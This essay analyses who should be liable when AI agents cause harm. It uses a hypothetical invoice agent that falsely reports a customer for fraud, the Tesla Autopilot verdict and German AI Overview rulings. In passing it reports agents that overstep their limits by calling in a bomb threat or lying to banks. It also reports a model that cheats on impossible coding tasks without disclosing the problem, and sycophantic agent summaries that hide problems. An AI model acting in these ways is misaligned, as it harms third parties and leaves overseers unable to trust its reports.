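Whenever an agent causes harm, the deployer can point to a prohibition that somebody failed to write, so an argument that relies only on that omission would work in every case. Desai and Riedl discuss a student who asks an agent to "help me cope with this boring class", and the agent calls in a bomb threat. Nobody would say that the student should have ruled out bomb threats in the request.

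Companies also sell agents partly on how little the user has to say. Desai and Riedl describe a user who asks for a two-week trip to Bora Bora with some beach time and "some cool experiences", and gets a complete, paid-for holiday within an hour. The user doesn't specify a budget, airline or hotel. A company that attracts users by promising that they can give such brief instructions is in a weak position to argue in court that the user should have given more detail.

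Even a well-worded instruction doesn't guarantee good behaviour. Gabison and Xian cite research from 2023 and 2024 in which models responded differently to paraphrases with the same meaning and performed worse when given irrelevant details. Newer models are probably less sensitive to both. But if the firm's seven-word instruction had produced polite reminders every week for a year, the firm had good reason to think it was adequate.

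The defence may also reward poor design, because a deployer whose product encourages vague instructions, like the dial in the experiments by Köbis and colleagues, would find it easier to blame the user.

The customer did not agree to anything, unlike the firm and the deployer, who chose to do business with each other.

The security expert Schneier (2026) argues in *AI and Liability* that if companies could disown their AI's mistakes, they would have a reason to replace human writers, lawyers and doctors with AI even where the humans did better work, because they would escape liability. Schneier concludes that the law should treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them.

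That conclusion doesn't settle who should pay in the invoice case. Schneier's examples mostly involve companies that use AI to deal with the public, as Air Canada did. The firm that used the agent to deal with its customers fits that description at least as well as the company that supplied the agent. The incentive argument is a good reason to compensate the customer, but a much weaker reason to make the supplier pay instead of the firm.

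### Do agents ask when something is missing?

A human assistant given an incomplete instruction can fill the gap sensibly or ask. Blaming the user's specification is a weaker defence if the deployer could have supplied an agent that did the same.

Developers train models to infer what users leave unsaid, but Riedl and Desai accept that circumstances can make the right inference unclear. Someone who sends an agent to buy groceries probably wants the best price, but just after a bird flu outbreak the agent has to choose between paying an unusually high price for eggs and coming back without any. They mention a real shopping agent that paid $31.43 for a dozen eggs, including taxes and fees. A human shopper would probably have called the user first. Only the user lost money, though, and one purchase by an early product is weak evidence of how often agents misjudge when to ask.

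When given impossible coding tasks in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, GPT-5.6 Sol usually cheated without clearly explaining the problem, while two Claude models almost always reported it. This evidence is indirect because the tasks weren't ambiguous, and an agent that reports an obstacle might still fail to notice an ambiguity. But the difference suggests that developers can train agents to report problems, and that deployers can choose a model that does.

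### Who could have prevented the harm most cheaply?

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed placing the cost of an accident on the party that could have avoided it at the lowest cost, often called the *cheapest cost avoider*. That party then has a reason to take the precaution, and nobody wastes money on a more expensive one. The principle aims to prevent accidents efficiently, so it can place the cost on a party that few people would call wicked.

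Suppose 10,000 firms use the deployer's agent, and each spends 20 minutes listing things the agent must never do. At $30 an hour, that costs $10 per firm, or $100,000 in total, and many of the lists would still omit banks' fraud pages. The deployer could block those pages for everyone with perhaps $5,000 of programming. It also sees complaints from all 10,000 firms, while most firms won't learn about false fraud reports until one affects them.

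The result is different if the ledger wrongly shows that a customer who paid in cash still owes money, and the agent sends that customer an unwanted reminder. The firm could have corrected the entry in five minutes, at a cost of $2.50, while the deployer would have had to investigate the accounts of 10,000 businesses. The firm was therefore the cheapest avoider.

The principle doesn't always favour the same party. Deployers and developers can usually prevent general dangers, such as an agent that lies to banks, more cheaply than users can, while users can usually correct facts about their own business more cheaply. One accident may involve both kinds of problem. A wrong ledger explains why the agent wrote to the customer, but not why it accused her of fraud.

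Gabison and Xian note that strict liability for AI providers would fit Calabresi's principle. They also present a rival approach based on the economist Ronald Coase's work. If the law is clear about who is liable, and the parties can bargain easily, they can move the risk by contract to whoever can bear it best. That may work between the firm and the deployer, but it can't work for the customer, who would have had to negotiate with a company she had never heard of about an agent she didn't know existed.

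Calabresi's principle is also weak here because it places liability on one party when several may need to take care. If the deployer bears the whole cost, the firm has less reason to keep its ledger up to date. Letting the deployer recover money from a careless user reduces that problem without reducing the victim's compensation.

### Five kinds of bad specification

"Bad specification" covers instructions that deserve very different treatment. The table gives five versions of the firm's instruction. The agency law column treats the agent as a human employee of the firm. The product law column concerns the deployer and ignores the usual exclusion of purely financial losses.

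| Kind | Example | Agency law | Product law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit order to do harm | "Report customer 114 for fraud. She owes nothing, but it will scare the others." | The firm is liable because it authorised the act | A foreseeable misuse, so the deployer is liable if a reasonable design would have refused |
| Ordinary omission | "Get our overdue invoices paid by Friday." | The report is unauthorised, but the firm is probably still liable | Normal use, so only the agent's safety is in question |
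| Truly ambiguous order | "Flag customer 114 with her bank." | Authorised if the employee's reading was reasonable | Probably a defect if the agent could easily have asked |
| Ignored warning or disabled safeguard | The ordinary request, after the firm saw a false report and switched off approvals | The firm is liable, and also careless in its supervision | A foreseeable misuse, so the deployer may need more than a warning |
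| Deliberate vagueness | "Get them paid by Friday, whatever it takes, and spare me the details." | Harsh methods may be authorised if an employee would reasonably read it that way | Often foreseeable, especially if the product invites vague goals |

A deployer has its best claim to owe nothing when the user explicitly ordered the harm. If the agent had sensible safeguards and the firm using it deliberately got around them, that firm is responsible for the harm. Riedl and Desai expect trained models to refuse many malicious requests, but they note that a determined user can run a base model that never had this training. A deployer shouldn't have to pay if its own product was never involved.

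But if an ordinary commercial agent sends a report that the user has just described as false, the deployer has left out a basic safeguard. The deployer should then be liable to the customer for her whole loss, and should recover all or nearly all of it from the firm, because the firm meant to hurt her.

*An ordinary omission* should not reduce the deployer's liability at all. A useful test is whether a competent human assistant would have needed the missing words. For example, a bookkeeper doesn't need to be told to collect debts "without lying to anyone's bank". If no reasonable user would have included the words, omitting them isn't a fault, so there is also nothing to recover from the firm.

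Some omissions are careless because only the firm knew the missing facts. If the owner knew that the ledger was a month out of date and didn't mention it, the firm should bear the cost of any unjustified reminders. It still shouldn't bear much of the cost of a fraud report, because even a customer who really was a month late wouldn't have committed fraud.

*A truly ambiguous order* has two reasonable readings. "Flag customer 114 with her bank" could mean asking the bank about a missing transfer or reporting her for fraud. Whether the agent should stop and ask depends on the likelihood and cost of a mistake:

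*ask if (chance of misreading the order) × (loss from a mistake) > (cost of asking)*

If the owner needs a minute to answer, asking costs 50 cents. A false fraud report costs $100,000, so the agent should ask even if the chance of a misreading is only one in 200,000. If the worst result is a $5 courier fee, it should ask only if the chance exceeds one in ten. Under this rule the agent can handle most small doubts alone, which matters because an agent that asked about everything would be useless.

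The deployer should pay the customer in full if its agent chose the dangerous reading of an ambiguous instruction without asking. The firm that wrote the instruction might contribute a little if the ambiguity was obvious. Often it won't be obvious to the people who wrote it, because they already know what they mean.

Ignoring a clear warning or switching off a safeguard is careless. The firm in this example knew that the agent had made a false report and could have prevented the next one by leaving a setting unchanged, so it should bear a large part of the final cost.

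The owner's share of the blame depends on how specific the warning was. An owner learns almost nothing from "Automated actions may have unintended effects," but knows exactly what to worry about after reading "this agent has accused a customer of fraud." The agent's own reports matter too. Gabison and Xian warn that models can be *sycophantic*, meaning they tend to give the answers people would like to hear, which makes them harder to supervise. An owner who reads every weekly summary may still miss a problem if the summaries are always cheerful.

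The deployer should still be liable to the customer if it could have foreseen that users would switch the safeguard off and could easily have kept it on for the most dangerous actions. The customer had no access to the setting and never saw the warning.

Giving an AI agent deliberately vague instructions is closer to ordering misconduct than to forgetting to forbid it. A firm that hopes for a dishonest result and deliberately avoids learning about it should pay most of the damages.

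A firm that writes a short instruction with bad intent is hard to tell apart from one that is merely brief. The deployer has a financial reason to see bad intent in every short instruction, and it usually holds the logs. It should therefore have to prove intent with more than the instruction's brevity, such as evidence that the firm set a target the agent couldn't reach honestly.

In all five cases, the customer's claim against the deployer should depend on how the deployer designed and ran its product. The firm's wording matters mainly for who ultimately pays. The European Union's product rules already work roughly this way, since a third party's fault doesn't reduce what a liable company owes the victim, but the rules in American states with several liability don't.

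This approach is hard on a deployer that is only slightly at fault when the user can't pay. But the deployer can insure itself, raise its prices or refuse risky users, while the customer could do none of these things to protect herself from someone else's agent.

### A careless driver and a car that kept count

In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a jury considered a similar defence. Tesla's Autopilot could steer and control speed but required the driver to pay attention, so it was a driver-assistance system rather than an AI agent that works alone. The driver's conduct was worse than most bad instructions, so the case is a hard test of whether a company should still pay.

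The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) sets out the facts. On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo with Autopilot on. The system limited the car to 45 miles an hour on that kind of road, but McGee pressed the accelerator and reached 62. He dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car ran a stop sign and hit a parked Chevrolet, which struck two people standing nearby. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, died, and Dillon Angulo was seriously injured.

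McGee told the emergency operator that he hadn't been looking. He later agreed that stopping at signs was his job and that nothing had prevented him from avoiding the crash. Each time he turned on automatic steering, the car had issued a reminder to keep his hands on the wheel. According to the owner's manual, the feature was only for fully attentive drivers on highways and similar roads.

Other facts counted against Tesla. The car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the parked Chevrolet, but it didn't warn McGee about them or use its emergency brakes. Tesla also let drivers use Autopilot on roads that its manual listed as unsuitable. In three months, McGee had received 23 "strikeouts" for inattentive driving. He had often responded by pulling over, shifting into park and back into drive, and continuing with Autopilot on. Tesla recorded this misuse but didn't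 significantly restrict his access.

The jury gave McGee 67% of the fault and Tesla 33%, as reported in Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025). The jury ordered Tesla to pay more than $42 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages.

So the defence reduced the compensation the company owed but did not eliminate it. If $42 million is 33% of the compensation, the whole loss was nearly $130 million, and McGee's share was more than $85 million. McGee had already settled with the victims, and unless that settlement was very large, most of the compensation the jury thought they deserved will never reach them. The punitive award obscures this shortfall by making the total look generous, but a victim who won only compensation would not have that extra money.

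It also mattered that the victims were bystanders. A driver who was 67% at fault and sued Tesla for his own injuries would have collected nothing in most states, according to Marquette University Law School. *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*, also from Marquette, describes the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, in which the driver who sued had been drinking and the jury found Tesla not at all to blame.

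Who could most easily have prevented the crash depends on the period considered. Neither side disputed that McGee was better placed than Tesla in the last five seconds, when he only had to look up. But during the previous three months, Tesla could have locked him out of Autopilot after his fifth or tenth strikeout. Similarly, a deployer that keeps logs may have no chance to stop one false report at two in the morning, but it can act on the earlier ones.

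The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which three other business groups joined, makes a serious case for Tesla. It argues that no car on sale in 2019 could have prevented the crash, that makers don't have to produce foolproof products, and that holding them liable for one driver's recklessness will discourage them from adding safety features. It adds that some of the proposed safeguards create risks, since a car that brakes for objects outside its lane will sometimes brake for nothing, and the car behind may hit it.

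The brief's best point is about causation. The victims' own experts accepted that McGee might have been distracted by his phone without Autopilot, and that blocking Autopilot on that road wouldn't have stopped him from accelerating. Other drivers have run the same stop sign without Autopilot. The experts replied that Autopilot had made him complacent, and McGee did testify that he thought the car would stop for a parked vehicle.

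The argument about technology is less convincing for restricting where drivers could use Autopilot. The car already applied a lower speed limit on roads that weren't highways, which suggests it could distinguish them from highways. Locking out a driver with 23 strikeouts would also have needed little new technology, since the car already counted them.

The verdict may still be overturned on appeal. Judge Beth Bloom upheld it in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla appealed to the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) lists the case as pending. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of Florida,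 Alabama and Georgia have asked the court to throw out the judgment or at least reduce the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages.

Even if the verdict stands, McGee's 67% share of the blame doesn't show how much the invoice firm deserves. McGee was at the controls and had agreed to watch the road, whereas the firm bought an agent so that nobody would have to watch. The firm's only mistake was to specify too little, so a jury that blamed it as much as McGee would be punishing it for using the product as intended.

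### "Users can check"

German courts have considered a related defence, in which the company blames people for trusting the AI's answer. In the leading case, an AI had falsely connected the victims with fraud, much as happened to the customer in the invoice case.

LG München I (2026), a regional court in Munich, ruled on May 28 in favour of two related publishing companies. When someone searched Google for one publisher's online shop together with the German word for a scam, Google's AI-written overview described the shop as known for dubious practices. The AI had confused the publishers with other companies, and none of the web pages it linked to made the connection.

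Google's own autocomplete had suggested adding "scam" after the business's name, which the court mentioned only in passing. The product thus helped write an instruction that its maker might later criticise. A company could argue, for example, that a person who types "scam" after a business's name should expect a bad result.

Google argued that users could check the overview's links and that they knew not to trust AI blindly. The court replied that someone who makes a false statement isn't excused because others could discover it is false. A newspaper is liable for a misleading front page even if the article inside is accurate, because many people read only the front page. The overview was complete in itself and had no warning that it might be unreliable, so users had no reason to check it. The court added that the feature would be much less useful if everyone had to read all the sources.

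A deployer can't easily claim both that its AI agent saves users the trouble of supervising the work and that users should have supervised it.

The court's other reasons fit the idea of the cheapest cost avoider. Only Google could influence the algorithms, and it could compare the overview with the sources. If Google weren't responsible, the publishers would have little protection, because the linked websites hadn't made the false claims. The customer would also have little protection if the deployer could blame a firm that had no money and had never asked for a fraud report.

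The ruling is a limited guide to damages. The court ordered Google to stop making the claims, which German law allows without proof of fault. It didn't award compensation or divide responsibility between Google and anyone else. The publishers had also warned Google before they sued, whereas the customer lost her money before she could warn anybody. The court left open whether a duty to check might begin only after a warning.

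Google was set to appeal the decision, according to *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026). In a statement quoted in The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026), the company said that the ruling is not final and that "people can dig deeper and verify".

Four days after the Munich ruling, a Berlin court rejected trademark and unfair-competition claims over AI search results. According to Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), the Berlin judges thought that users understand these answers as summaries of other people's websites and that the search company only provides the technical framework. The claims were different, so the decisions don't strictly conflict, but the two courts clearly had different views of what users expect.

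A court in Aachen agreed with the Munich court on September 24. *Google haftet für den KI-Modus* (Pfitzer, 2026) describes the case, in which Google's AI Mode attributed another professor's criminal conviction to a doctor. He told Google about the error twice, and it refused to act. The court observed that Google would have discovered the claims were false if it had simply put his objections to its own AI. *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) lists further decisions from Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm that lean toward the Munich court's position. The Hamm court allowed an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice, which may settle the matter.

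### Making the user pay afterwards

The bad-specification defence is best used after the deployer has paid the customer. The deployer can then reasonably ask the firm to contribute if the firm was careless. The dispute is between two parties that chose to work together, and the customer doesn't have to wait for the result.

A deployer may prefer to settle the matter in advance through its terms of service, which could require the user to supervise the agent and to repay anything the deployer owes to outsiders (an *indemnity*). If the firm using the agent is 30% at fault for a $100,000 loss, it would owe $30,000 under contribution based on fault but could owe the full $100,000 under an indemnity. These terms do not bind the injured customer, who did not sign them.

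A full indemnity makes some sense when a bank orders a custom agent and its lawyers negotiate the price. It makes much less sense when a small firm clicks "accept". The firm would pay for design faults it could not see or correct, and the deployer would have less reason to fix them. Contribution based on fault avoids this, because the firm pays only for what it did wrong.

Courts should also be sceptical of terms that contradict how the product works. Tesla told drivers in its manual to use automatic steering only on highways, but the car let them use it elsewhere. Similarly, if a deployer's terms require users to review every message before it is sent, but its agent sends messages all night without asking, the deployer doesn't expect users to follow that rule.

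The right to recover money from a user is worth little if the user has none, and the prospect of a lawsuit won't make a nearly bankrupt firm more careful. The deployer has better tools for such users that work before anyone gets hurt. It can charge more for risky tasks, require insurance, limit what a new user's agent may do, and suspend an account after the first false report.
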